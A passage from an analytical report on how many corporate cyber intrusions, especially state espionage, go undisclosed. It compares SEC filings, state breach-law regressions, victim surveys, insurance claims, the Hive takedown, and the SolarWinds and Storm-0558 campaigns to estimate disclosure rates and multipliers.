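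The filings also contain little information about losses. In the Paul Hastings study, under 10% of disclosures described the incident's material impact. Debevoise found a higher share among Item 1.05 filers, with seven of 26 companies identifying such an impact at first and two more doing so in amendments. Greenberg Traurig found six such companies among its 15, but it found no company that had confirmed a material impact in an amendment, which conflicts with Debevoise's count. The studies cover different filings and periods, and the firms may read vague wording differently.

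Companies that report under Item 1.05 tend to have suffered attacks that are hard to overlook. In Debevoise's review, 65% of them disclosed a disruption to their operations, sometimes because they had shut systems down themselves. The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident. A spy who copies files for a year without disrupting systems is harder to notice and leaves the company less to describe.

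### Filings about state espionage

Three of the first 26 companies initially said that a state might be involved. Two of them, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said in January 2024 filings that Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service, had got into some of their employees' email accounts. The third later amended its filing to say that the attackers were criminals, which leaves two confirmed espionage cases among the 26.

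Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said in their filings that the incident had not materially affected their operations. They filed before the May 2024 guidance, when cautious companies used Item 1.05 even for incidents they might not have had to report. A company in the same position today could reasonably use Item 8.01 or file nothing. The rule may therefore bring less espionage to light in later years than the early filings suggest.

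According to F5 (2025), the Justice Department decided on 12 September 2025 that a delay in disclosing an intrusion at the company was warranted, and F5 made its filing the following month. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, reports that investigators linked the intrusion to UNC5221, a Chinese espionage group that had been in F5's network for more than a year. The intruders took source code for BIG-IP, F5's main line of networking products, and some files with details of how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an emergency directive requiring federal agencies to list and patch their F5 devices.

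F5 had reasons to disclose its breach apart from the SEC rule, because its customers needed to protect themselves. A pharmaceutical company that loses a formula, or a chipmaker that loses a layout, usually has no customers who need to act. F5's disclosure is therefore weak evidence that the rule leads companies to disclose thefts that harm only themselves.

The rule also revealed little about Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose break-ins at American telephone companies became public in autumn 2024. No company in Debevoise's review named the group in an Item 1.05 filing. AT&T filed under that item in July 2024, but about a different breach, in which hackers stole call and text records of nearly all its customers.

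Some companies have recently used the voluntary item to report intrusions involving technical files. Analog Devices, a chipmaker, reported in July 2026 that an intruder had taken files and that it did not expect the incident to be material. IEH Corporation, which makes electrical connectors, reported in August that someone had broken into an employee's mailbox containing engineering documents and possibly export-controlled technical information. It had no evidence that the intruder had taken anything. Neither company named a state, so these cases may not be espionage. Amgen, by contrast, used Item 1.05 in July 2026 after an intruder took proprietary data and patients' health information. It judged the incident material because of the volume and possible sensitivity of the files.

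If the rule covers 5,000 companies, the two and a half years to June 2026 contain 12,500 firm-years. The three known espionage filings then amount to one per 4,200 or so firm-years, or about 0.02%. In the German panel survey, roughly 0.9% of establishments noticed or suspected a hacking attack for espionage in a year, a rate more than 30 times as high. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the survey includes suspicions and immaterial cases. But the listed companies are larger on average and probably more attractive to spies, which should raise their rate relative to the survey's.

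### Where the rule stands in December 2026

Companies were still filing under Item 1.05 in late July 2026, but the SEC's leaders want to reduce what companies must disclose. In February, its chairman, Paul Atkins, and the director of its corporate finance division said that disclosure should be limited to the minimum effective amount and based on financial materiality, according to JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026). The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, reported that a draft proposal to reduce disclosure for all companies had gone to the White House for review and that the SEC might vote to propose it as early as September.

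The review centres on Regulation S-K, the rules for what companies say in their annual reports and similar documents. Regulation S-K covers the annual description of how a company manages its cybersecurity risks, but the duty to report an incident comes from Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The changes that the CHRO Association mentions concern executive pay. Even a proposal to change Item 1.05 would normally need a public comment period and a second vote, so one made in autumn 2026 would be very unlikely to have ended the duty by December.

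Trade associations have asked the SEC to rescind the incident rule, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. They argue that the rule causes premature disclosure that is less useful to investors. They say companies would still have to disclose material risks and incidents under older rules, and could use Item 8.01. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want it to cover only incidents that cause "actual harm" and material disruption, as a rule for banks does.

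That narrower definition might make little difference for ransomware, but it would exclude most espionage, because copying a file doesn't disrupt anything. A stricter focus on financial materiality would have a similar effect, since companies struggle to put a value on a stolen secret.

### Measuring what a legal duty does

The SEC rule applied to nearly every listed company at once, so it is hard to tell what would have happened without it. State breach-notification laws allow a better comparison because they differ. Bisogni and colleagues used these differences to estimate how much particular legal duties add to the number of breaches made public.

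They took 1,502 breaches that became public in 2014 and 2015 and counted them by state, year and sector. The sectors were finance, medicine, education, government, and retail and other business. A negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce, then related the number of breaches to the number of organizations and the provisions of each state's law. The effects multiply:

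**expected public breaches = organizations × base rate × sector factor × factor for each legal provision**

Each factor is the exponential of a coefficient. For example, the coefficient for attorneys general who publish breach letters is 0.361, and e^0.361 is 1.43, a 43% increase.

| Provision in state law | Change in public breaches | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general receives letters and publishes them | +43% | +7% to +93% |
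| Attorney general receives letters without publishing them | +5% | −14% to +28% |
| Company must notify credit agencies | +34% | +11% to +61% |
| Company may skip notice if it finds harm unlikely | −21% | −35% to −3% |
| Law caps the penalties | −5% | −20% to +12% |
| Customers can sue over a missing notice | +13% | −6% to +35% |

The model predicts about 7.5 public breaches a year among 200,000 retail and other businesses in a state that has an exemption for harmless breaches and provides for neither public letters nor notices to credit agencies. The prediction would rise to about 18 if the state dropped the exemption and introduced the other two provisions, even though the same number of breaches would have occurred.

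The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have become public nationwide in 2015 if every state had used the strict version of these three provisions, compared with the actual 781. Publication and notices to credit agencies account for most of the difference. If every state had required both but also allowed the exemption, the model predicts a total of 1,005.

These figures imply that the public saw about 62% of the breaches it would have seen under uniformly strict laws, a multiplier of 1.6. That is well below the factor of nearly three from the crude comparison with the four publishing states. It also leaves out breaches that companies never detected and those they would have hidden even under the stricter laws, so it is not a multiplier for all breaches.

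The provisions that create more witnesses had the clearest effects. Penalties had no significant effect, and Bisogni and colleagues conclude that companies care more about damage to their reputation if a hidden breach comes out. This is plausible and fits the threshold model, in which the decision to disclose depends largely on what outsiders might suspect. But the result is also compatible with penalties having a moderate effect. For example, the interval for customers' right to sue extends to a 35% increase, about as large as the estimated effect of telling credit agencies.

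The model assumes that an organization in a given sector is equally likely to suffer a breach in every state. If the publishing states have more attractive targets, the estimated effect of their laws will include some breaches that result from heavier attacks. Only California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont published letters throughout the period, so one unusual state among them could affect the result. Adding crime rates, household income and the density of firms did not decisively change the result, though none of these directly measures how attractive a company is to hackers.

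Another problem is that the data assigns each breach to the location of the company's headquarters, while notification duties depend on where the affected customers live. A company that operates nationwide may follow the strictest state's law everywhere, which would make states look more alike than their laws are and hide part of the laws' effect. Bisogni and colleagues repeated the analysis without finance and business, the sectors with the most multi-state companies, and the direction of the effects did not change.

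Sector made a much bigger difference than law. Public breaches per organization were about four times as common in finance as in retail and other business, nine times in medicine and twelve times in education. Federal law adds notification duties in finance and medicine, which explains some of this. Poor detection may also help explain the low rate in business. In the breach letters, 133 business breaches came from hacking, compared with 107 predicted from the average pattern across sectors, while only 29 were accidental disclosures, compared with a predicted 51. Businesses may be noticing fewer of their own mistakes. Bisogni and colleagues take this as a sign that businesses miss a significant number of breaches, and many targets of industrial espionage would fall in this sector.

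The regression covers breaches of personal data, so its percentages can't be applied directly to espionage. But the exemption for harmless breaches resembles the SEC's materiality test, because both let the company decide whether the harm is large enough to report. With personal data, that discretion reduced the number of breaches made public by about a fifth. The reduction is probably larger for stolen trade secrets, because the harm is harder to assess and no customers expect to be notified.

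### Reports that only governments see

Other laws require companies to report to a government agency instead of the public. In the United States, defense contractors that hold certain sensitive information must report cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering them. Their contracts require this whether or not investors would care about the incident, and defense technology is an obvious target for foreign spies. The department should therefore learn of espionage that companies never disclose on a Form 8-K. It must protect information that would identify the contractor, so outsiders cannot use the reports to list victims by name.

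The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will extend confidential reporting to companies in sectors such as energy, communications and finance. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Sheriffs Continue to Multiply and Crack Down* gives its deadlines as 72 hours for an incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment. The reports go to CISA, and the duty to file them depends on a detailed rule that the agency has to write. It published a draft in April 2024, missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. The act exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists will not be able to obtain them that way.

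The European Union's NIS2 directive requires many medium-sized and large organizations in important sectors to send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Member states had to put it into national law by October 2024, and many were late. Authorities can inform the public when they consider it necessary, but otherwise they keep the reports to themselves. Every three months, the authorities send anonymized summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency. A researcher could use such totals to see how many incidents a sector reports, but not to check whether a particular case is already on a public list.

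Bisogni and colleagues' results suggest that breach reports add little to the public count when officials keep them private. Where state attorneys general received breach letters but didn't publish them, the number of public breaches was only 5% higher than where they received none, a difference that could easily be chance. The letters clearly increased the count only where officials published them.

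Confidential reporting can also mislead anyone who estimates the hidden cases from the shares at each stage. In the earlier invented example, spies compromised 100 companies, 50 found out, 20 told somebody and 5 became public. Suppose a new law makes 40 of the 50 report to an agency that publishes nothing. The number of public cases stays at 5 and the multiplier at 20, but the share of notified cases that become public falls from a quarter to an eighth. An analyst who raises the notification share to 80% and keeps the old publication share will calculate a multiplier of 10 and estimate 50 compromises instead of 100.

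## Multiplying disclosed cases by an estimated disclosure rate

The simplest way to correct a public count is to divide it by the share of cases that become public. To estimate that share, a researcher needs a reference sample, a second and more complete source of cases for at least part of the population, and checks how many of its cases the public also knows about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a security firm has investigated 50 compromises in an industry and that 5 of them became public. The disclosure rate is 10% and the multiplier is 10. If the public knows of 12 compromises in the whole industry, the estimated total is 120:

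**estimated total = public count ÷ share of the reference sample that became public**

Cases in the reference sample must be as likely to become public as cases outside it, though the sample doesn't have to contain every case. If the security firm works mainly for listed companies, which have to tell investors about material incidents, the 10% disclosure rate is probably too high for the rest of the industry, which would make the estimate of 120 too low. The rate is also uncertain because of chance, since 5 disclosed cases out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 22%, which gives multipliers from about 5 to 30.

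Researchers have used victim surveys, insurance claims and criminals' own records as reference samples. Surveys and claims include only incidents that victims noticed, so a multiplier based on either corrects for victims' failure to disclose incidents but not for their failure to detect them. Criminals' records can include incidents that victims never noticed, but investigators rarely obtain these records.

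### Victim surveys

In 2005 the FBI surveyed 2,000 organizations in four US states. Nearly nine in ten had suffered a computer security incident that year, but only 9% of those attacked had alerted law enforcement, according to *FBI survey finds cybercrime rising* (2006). Many of the others thought the attack was not illegal or that the police could do little about it. Dividing the number of organizations that went to the police by 0.09 would give an estimate of the total number attacked, about eleven times as many.

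The same multiplier would be wrong for estimating the number of attacks. A fifth of the organizations had suffered 20 or more attacks, and an organization that reported only one presumably counted as having alerted the police. If 100 organizations suffer 20 attacks each and nine of them report one attack each, 9% of the organizations have reported an attack but only 0.45% of the attacks have been reported, so the multiplier for attacks is about 222.

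Many companies don't answer surveys. The US Justice Department's statistics bureau surveyed 36,000 businesses about cybercrime and got 8,079 responses, or 22%. NIST, the US standards agency, nevertheless called this the most statistically reliable data it could find on American cybercrime losses. Companies that do answer may leave out incidents, and Bellert and colleagues note that they have strategic reasons to do so even when the survey is confidential. A company that hides an incident from both the public and the survey drops out of the reference sample. The sample overrepresents candid companies as a result, which makes the disclosure rate look too high and the multiplier too low.

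Surveys also tend to ask whether the victim told the police or another authority. Researchers can use the resulting reporting rate to scale up police figures, but not a count of publicly named victims, because the police and the public know of different cases.

### Where "15% reported" comes from

The U.S. Department of Justice's web page *Financial Fraud Crime Victims* gives a widely repeated estimate that 15% of American fraud victims report the crime to law enforcement, but it cites no source. The page is mostly about individuals, and it lists shame and embarrassment among their reasons for not reporting.

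The figure probably comes from a survey that Titus, Heinzelmann and Boyle described in *Victimization of Persons by Fraud* (1995). In November 1991, interviewers telephoned 1,246 American adults and asked about 21 specific kinds of fraud, such as fake prizes, bogus charities and dishonest car repairs, and then about any other kind. The respondents described 711 incidents from the previous year, 279 of which had succeeded. They had reported 15% of the incidents to an authority. Of those reports, 62% went to law enforcement, and most of the rest went to consumer protection agencies or Better Business Bureaus, which are private organizations. About 9% of all incidents were therefore reported to law enforcement.

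By the late 1990s, the figure's meaning had changed. *Economic Crime*, a fact sheet from the Justice Department's criminal justice reference service (NCJRS), cites the survey as evidence that as few as 15% of fraud victims report to the police or other law enforcement agencies. The original figure was a share of incidents rather than victims, and it included reports to consumer agencies.

Later sources applied the 15% figure for fraud to hacking. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center repeated it in a passage about internet crime in its *2016 Internet Crime Report*, with a footnote to the Justice Department page. In *FBI* (Krebs on Security, 2017), an article about that report, the journalist Brian Krebs used the figure to scale up $1.33 billion of reported losses to about $9 billion, and also applied it to ransomware. Bellert and colleagues cite the Justice Department page for the claim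 that only 15% of cyber incidents are reported.

For consumer fraud, 15% is about right. A 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey covered seven types of personal financial fraud, and about 14% of victims had gone to the police, according to Police and Security News' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (2021). But both surveys asked individuals about fraud, so neither measured how often companies report intrusions.

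Other estimates are similar. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a statement by the head of the FBI's complaint centre that complaints in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of American cybercrime victims, though they could not establish its basis. They also give figures of about 14% for the UK and 10% to 18% for businesses. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the figures cover different crimes and different kinds of report.

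Lukosiute and colleagues also show how much the estimate depends on the assumed reporting rate. Victims reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI centre in 2024. Scaling from the American economy to the world's gives global losses of about $630 billion at a 10% reporting rate and about $70 billion at a 90% rate. The calculation assumes that unreported crimes cost as much on average as reported ones. If victims with larger losses report more often, a multiplier that is right for the number of crimes will overstate the losses.

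### Insurance claims against public incidents

A company that wants its insurer to pay for an incident must report it to the insurer, even if it tells nobody else. In 2022, researchers working with Verisk, which supplies data and risk models to insurers, used insurance claims to estimate how many American cyber incidents are missing from public databases. They compared more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies, and the claims made under them, with more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents collected over several decades.

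The study's under-reporting factor is a multiplier. For companies with a given revenue, it is a ratio of two frequencies:

**factor = (claims ÷ policy-years) ÷ (public incidents ÷ companies)**

In a hypothetical example, companies of a certain size make 2 claims per 100 policy-years, and 20 out of 10,000 such companies have a public incident in a year. The frequencies are 2% and 0.2%, so the factor is 10. In practice, most individual companies have had no incident, so the researchers averaged the frequencies over companies with similar revenues and fitted a smooth curve to each set of averages. The factor at any revenue is the height of the claims curve divided by the height of the public-incident curve.

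The factor varied most with revenue. It could exceed 100 for the smallest companies and approached one for the largest. Part of this gap may come from the data, because the study's list of companies contains far more firms with under 15 employees than the US census does. If the list overcounts small firms, public incidents look rarer among them than they are, which makes the factor too high.

The researchers had too few incidents to fit a separate curve for every combination of revenue, incident type and industry, so they assumed that type and industry each multiply the revenue factor by a fixed amount. For ransomware, the 95% confidence interval for this amount runs from 1.1 to 5.5. If the revenue factor is 10, the ransomware factor would be between 11 and 55. The interval for hacking lies entirely below the one for ransomware. The researchers attribute this to American law, which requires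 companies to give notice of many data breaches but had no similar requirement for ransomware.

Among five industries, wholesale trade had the highest factor, at 4.2. Retail trade and manufacturing were below one. Retailers hold a lot of consumers' personal data and so have more legal duties to disclose, which might explain the difference between retail and wholesale. But manufacturers, like wholesalers, sell mostly to other businesses, and their factor was among the lowest. The wholesale factor was also unstable. The researchers set aside a third of their data as a test, and the factor calculated from that third fell below the range predicted from the rest.

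An industry factor below one is possible because it only lowers the revenue factor. If the revenue factor is 10 and the industry factor is 0.5, five incidents still occur for every public one. But a combined factor below one is impossible in reality, since it would mean that more incidents became public than took place. The study's combined estimates fall below one for retailers with revenues above roughly $10 million, which the researchers take as a sign that the effects of revenue and industry may not be separable there. In the test data, the revenue factor alone also fell below one for companies with revenues above $100 million. The researchers attribute this to chance, because the estimates are imprecise at that size.

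Another possible cause is that large companies may pay for small incidents themselves, particularly those that cost less than the policy's deductible, so these incidents don't appear in the claims. The two frequencies may also cover different periods. The study divides claims by policy-years but public incidents by the number of companies, and its description of the method doesn't mention a matching time period. If the public frequency includes several years of incidents, all the factors are too low.

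The researchers estimate that public databases contain about 3% of all incidents, which implies a multiplier of 33. Most American companies have revenues under $1 million, and the average mostly reflects their incidents. For large manufacturers, the study's curve gives a multiplier close to one, so using 33 would greatly overestimate the number of incidents.

Even the estimates for large companies reveal little about espionage. A company can claim only for an intrusion it has found, and only for costs that its policy covers. Cyber policies typically cover investigations, legal claims and interrupted business, but not the value of a stolen design. A company that wants to keep a theft secret may also prefer to pay for the investigation rather than file a claim. Any espionage that did lead to a claim would fall into the same categories as thefts of personal data, which companies often have to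 disclose. Microsoft's revenue was far above $100 million when hackers entered its database of unfixed bugs, yet the public didn't learn of that breach for more than four years.

### What the FBI saw inside Hive

Hive was a ransomware gang that rented its software to other criminals. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) says that it targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries and that the FBI had been inside its computer networks since late July 2022. At a press conference on 26 January 2023, FBI director Christopher Wray said that agents had used the gang's control panel to identify victims and offer them decryption keys. He said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported potential issues to law enforcement during those seven months (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023).

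This is much better evidence than the 15%. The FBI could see whom the gang had attacked, so victims' reluctance to talk did not shrink the reference sample. Undetected cases hardly matter either, because a ransomware gang has to contact its victims to get paid.

The 20% figure is only a remark at a press conference. Attorney General Merrick Garland spoke of assisting over 300 victims since July, and Wray spoke of offering keys to over 1,300. Neither specified which victims the 20% referred to, so it could mean about 60 reports or about 260. The figure would also be too low if victims in other countries reported to their local police without the FBI hearing of it. This could matter because *Ransomware takedown adds fuel to govt disclosure push* (2023) describes the figure as covering victims across the globe, although Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) says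 that most were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

The operation may also have affected the rate. The FBI contacted some victims before they had decided whether to call, and Wray did not explain how the FBI counted them.

Hive's victims also included many organizations unlike the usual targets of industrial espionage. The 20% is the share of victims that reported to the police, so a multiplier of 5 would apply to the number of those reports, not to the number of victims named in public, which could be higher or lower because leak pages also expose some victims.

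| Rate | Who or what it covers | What counts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Attacked organizations in four US states, 2005 | Telling law enforcement | Survey of 2,000 organizations |
| 15% | Incidents of personal fraud, 1991 | Telling any authority | Survey of 1,246 adults |
| 14% | Victims of personal financial fraud, 2017 | Telling the police | National survey |
| 10–12% | US cybercrime victims, 2016 | Complaining to the FBI centre | Official's statement, basis unclear |
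| About 20% | Hive victims, 2022–23 | Telling law enforcement | FBI access to the gang's systems |
| About 3% | US cyber incidents | Appearing in a public database | Insurance claims |

Only the last of these rates concerns public knowledge.

### An uncertain rate raises the expected total

If the disclosure rate is exactly 10%, the correct multiplier is 10. If the rate is instead equally likely to be 5% or 15%, it still averages 10%, but the possible multipliers are 20 and 6.7, which average 13.3. Uncertainty about the rate raises the expected multiplier because a drop in the rate increases the multiplier by more than an equal rise reduces it.

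The effect can be much larger when very low rates are possible. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a share with a beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a + b). Beta(2, 18) has a mean of 0.1. A researcher who began by considering every rate equally likely, and then saw 1 case out of 18 become public, would end up with this distribution. Writing p for the disclosure rate, the expected multiplier is

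**E[1/p] = (a + b − 1) / (a − 1) = 19 / 1 = 19**

This is nearly twice the multiplier of 10 that comes from dividing one by the average rate. The formula follows from the beta density, which is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Multiplying this expression by 1/p lowers the first exponent by one, which gives the shape of a beta distribution with parameters a − 1 and b. The expected multiplier is the ratio of the areas under the new and original curves, which simplifies to the expression above.

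If a is one or less, the area under the new curve is infinite, and so is the expected multiplier. A small reference sample can easily produce this result. If none of the 18 cases had become public, the researcher's distribution would be Beta(1, 19), which has a mean of 5% but an infinite expected multiplier.

An industry of 200 companies can't have an infinite number of victims, so the researcher has to rule out some of the lowest rates on other grounds. Very low rates strongly affect the average even when it is finite. Under Beta(2, 18), there is only a 1.5% chance that the rate is below 1%, but such rates account for about a sixth of the expected multiplier of 19. The median multiplier is about 11.5, and the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 4 to 53. The median and range are usually the better summary because they depend less on rates that nobody can measure. Someone who needs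 the expected number of victims, such as to budget for losses, has to use the mean and should state the minimum rate assumed.

The public count is uncertain too, especially when it is small. With 3 public cases and a known disclosure rate of 10%, the estimate is 30. If cases become public independently of one another, a count of 3 is compatible with an expected count of about 0.6 to 8.8, and so with a total of about 6 to 88. When there are no public cases, the method gives a total of zero, even though ten compromises would produce no public cases about 35% of the time at a disclosure rate of 10%.

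### Applying a ransomware rate to espionage

In the earlier example of 100 ransomware attacks and 100 espionage compromises, using the disclosure rate for both crimes combined produced an espionage estimate that was a tenth of the true total. A larger sample can't fix that kind of error.

A ransomware rate can be used for espionage only if it measures the same outcome as the count it corrects. The Hive figure does not measure public naming, so it cannot correct a list of publicly named victims. Nearly all ransomware victims know that they are victims, so a ransomware rate can stand in only for the disclosure rate, and the analyst still has to multiply it by a detection rate for espionage.

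The hardest condition to meet is that a company that discovers espionage must be as likely to disclose it as one that discovers ransomware, after adjusting for differences such as size, industry and legal duties. An analyst can adjust for size by calculating a disclosure rate for each company size and weighting the rates by the mix of espionage targets. Suppose that 5% of small companies and 50% of large ones disclose ransomware. If 90% of ransomware victims are small, the overall rate is 9.5%, which gives a multiplier of about 10.5. If 80% of espionage targets are large, the adjusted rate is 41% and the multiplier falls to about 2.4.

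Adjusting the ransomware disclosure rate for company size could make the espionage estimate worse. Large companies may disclose ransomware because customers notice when their systems stop working, but customers don't notice when a spy copies files. If large companies disclose only 2% of espionage, the adjustment moves the multiplier further from the true value. Ransomware data alone can't be used to check for this error because they don't measure how often large companies disclose the espionage they find.

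In the fraud survey by Titus and colleagues, older people were victims less often than younger people but were much more likely to report the fraud. Fraud investigators, who saw mainly the cases that victims reported, often believed that older people were especially likely to be victims. A researcher who applied the reporting rate of older victims to everyone would underestimate fraud against the young.

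A ransomware multiplier is a plausible minimum for espionage when spies steal something that affects no customers, such as a design, because spies are harder to notice and their victims have less reason to speak. It's less safe as a minimum when spies take personal data, because notification laws then apply. In the insurance study, ransomware was less likely than other hacking to become public, apparently because it triggered those laws less often. The argument for a minimum also doesn't work for reports to governments, since defense contractors have to report intrusions and intelligence agencies sometimes discover the spying first and warn the victim. A better source for the rate is espionage campaigns in which investigators eventually learned how many organizations the spies had entered.

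## Espionage campaigns whose full victim count later became known

An investigator who follows one group of spies from victim to victim finds companies that would never have come forward. If the investigator also publishes the total number of victims, dividing the number of publicly named victims by that total gives a disclosure rate for espionage itself.

The self-disclosure ratio counts only victims that identified themselves within about a year of the campaign's exposure. The naming ratio also counts victims that journalists, officials or researchers identified, so it corresponds to the disclosure rate. Neither ratio measures the chance of detection, because investigators usually warn the victims they find. By the time the total is known, most of the companies in it have heard about the break-in, including many that would not have noticed it on their own.

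Two campaigns, SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon, have left enough public information to calculate both ratios for companies.

### SolarWinds

Between March and June 2020, about 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an update to its Orion network-monitoring software that contained a backdoor, a hidden way in. Russian spies had inserted it while SolarWinds was building the update, so the source code showed no trace of it and the update carried the company's genuine signature. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the spies used the backdoor in roughly a hundred organizations, where they forged login tokens and read email for months. None of the victims detected the entry, and the campaign became known because one of them, the security firm FireEye, later found the intruders in its own network.

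The gap between 18,000 and 100 comes from how the backdoor worked. At first it sent out only the name of the victim's internal network and a list of its security products, hidden in ordinary lookups of internet addresses. The spies read these messages and chose which backdoors to activate. Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* estimated that about 99.5% of the backdoors never got past this stage. That leaves about 90 of the 18,000, close to the official count of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, which White House adviser Anne Neuberger gave in February 2021 (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*).

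Even the smaller group includes firms the spies did not want. They activated the backdoor at a West Virginia manufacturer of windows and doors, apparently because they mistook its network name, WincoreWindows, for one of Microsoft's.

Other counts were lower. CRN's *Here Are 24 Reported Victims Of The SolarWinds Hack (So Far)* quotes FireEye's chief executive, who thought that 50 organizations had been "genuinely impacted", and Microsoft's president, who spoke of just over 40 of Microsoft's own customers. By September 2021, about two dozen firms had become publicly known as affected, according to Bing, Prentice and Menn (2021), in *Wide-ranging SolarWinds probe sparks fear in Corporate America*. The naming ratio therefore depends heavily on the total:

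| Total | What it counts | 24 names as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | Customers that installed the update | 0.13% |
| About 100 | Companies that the spies exploited | 24% |
| 50 | Organizations "genuinely impacted" | 48% |
| Just over 40 | Exploited customers of Microsoft | Just under 60% |

The total of 100 is the best of these, because installing the update did not by itself give the spies working access, and Microsoft could count only its own customers. But the two dozen names may not all belong to that hundred. Intel is among them, although it told reporters that it had found no sign of anyone using the backdoor. Data Center Dynamics' *Tech companies Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco installed SolarWinds malware* gives similar statements from Nvidia and VMware. If those statements are right, these companies belong only among the 18,000 that installed the update, and 24% is too high.

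A stricter count starts from *Security firms* (2021), a personal web page that lists when ten security and technology companies disclosed an attack by this group and whether the spies got in. The spies broke into seven of the ten through Orion: FireEye, Microsoft, Cisco, Mimecast, Fidelis, Palo Alto Networks and Qualys. Two more companies, Sana Biotech (found by Bing and colleagues) and the communications company Avaya, reported in their securities filings that the hackers had reached their systems. So seven to nine of about 100 companies disclosed their own breaches. The true number could be higher, since nobody searched every industry as thoroughly as the page covers security firms.

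At most three of the seven companies (FireEye, Microsoft and Mimecast) disclosed before an outsider had published evidence that they were affected, or was about to. Cisco disclosed on 21 December 2020, the day The Wall Street Journal named it among the companies that had installed the update. Fidelis, Palo Alto Networks and Qualys disclosed on 25 January 2021, the day Netresec published a list of network names that included theirs. Netresec had spent a week contacting the organizations on the list before publishing it.

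Netresec's list is also a small reference sample. It came from logs of the backdoor's internet lookups, which recorded victims whether or not they disclosed the attack. The list has 23 network names, two of them Cisco's, so it covers at most 22 organizations. Netresec marked nine names as confirmed. These belong to eight organizations, or 36% of 22. That is probably too high as a naming ratio for companies. Three of the eight were public bodies, and Netresec did not explain what it accepted as confirmation. It also said that many of the organizations it contacted already knew about the attack, even if they had not gone public.

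Almost none of this appeared in Form 8-K filings. Intelligize's *Huge Hack Highlights Disclosure Dilemma* found two companies that had filed one in the early weeks, FireEye and SolarWinds. It also cites a count by SEC commissioner Robert Jackson, who found such filings for only 4 of 82 earlier incidents at listed companies, or about 5%.

### What the SEC's request brought out

In June 2021 the SEC sought the missing disclosures by writing to companies that it believed the SolarWinds attack might have affected. In August it wrote again to those that had not replied. The letters went to hundreds of companies, though the government thought the spies had exploited only about a hundred.

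Answering was voluntary, but the terms put pressure on companies to do so. The SEC (2021) said a company could avoid enforcement over its earlier silence if it described how the attack had affected it and corrected any disclosure failure. The law firm Skadden warned its clients that the SEC intended to seek heavier penalties against companies that did not answer and were later found to have hidden something (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2021, *Recent SEC Enforcement Requests*).

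The SEC's request also required any company that had installed an infected version of the SolarWinds software to list every outside intrusion since October 2019 that had lasted more than 24 hours, however minor. The amnesty did not cover these other intrusions. To protect itself over SolarWinds, a company therefore had to tell the SEC about them, including any it had kept secret, and the agency might investigate each one.

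This was an excellent question for measuring undisclosed breaches because it covered breaches whether or not they were material, and it went to a defined group of companies under some threat of punishment. A consultant who worked with dozens of the recipients told Bing and colleagues that most companies had had unreported breaches in that period. If "most" means just over half over the 22 months to August 2021, and breaches struck companies at a constant rate, then roughly 30% of such companies suffered an undisclosed breach each year. This estimate rests on one anonymous remark about breaches of every kind, from someone who sells advice on them, and the recipients were not a random sample. But the consultant had seen companies prepare their answers.

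The answers went into a confidential investigation. The clearest public result came in October 2024, when the SEC settled with Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast for just under $7 million in total. According to the SEC's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, Unisys knew of two intrusions in which the attackers had copied gigabytes of data, but described such events to investors as hypothetical. Check Point also knew of an intrusion but described the risk only in generic terms. Avaya disclosed that the hackers had read a "limited number" of emails, but not that they had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. Check Point said its own investigation found no evidence of access to customer data, code or other sensitive information, according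 to PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures*.

Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*, a law firm's analysis, distinguishes Avaya and Mimecast, which had disclosed an attack but omitted details, from Check Point and Unisys, which had given only general warnings. The settlements therefore added at most two names to the two dozen, nearly four years after the campaign came to light. In scores of filings that Bing and colleagues reviewed, most companies that mentioned SolarWinds cited it only as an example of what might happen to them. Counting every filing that contained the word "SolarWinds" as a disclosure would therefore have greatly overstated the number of victims that came forward.

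### Storm-0558

*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel that investigated major incidents for the US government, reports that a Chinese group called Storm-0558 read email at 22 organizations and in more than 500 individual accounts in May and June 2023. The group got in by signing login tokens with a stolen Microsoft key. The total is unusually reliable because Microsoft's own systems had stopped using that key, so every login signed with it had to be the spies' work, and Microsoft could search its logs for all of them. Even so, Microsoft first told British authorities about three affected accounts and found more later.

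The total is little help in estimating how often companies disclose, because most of the victims were not companies. The 11 victims outside the United States included four government bodies, four educational institutions and only three private-sector organizations. The review names the State Department, the Commerce Department and the House of Representatives, which are 3 of the 22 organizations, or 14%. Microsoft named Commerce in a blog post without warning the department first. The review names none of the three private organizations. Even if none of them ever came forward, so small a sample would be compatible with a true disclosure rate as high as 63%.

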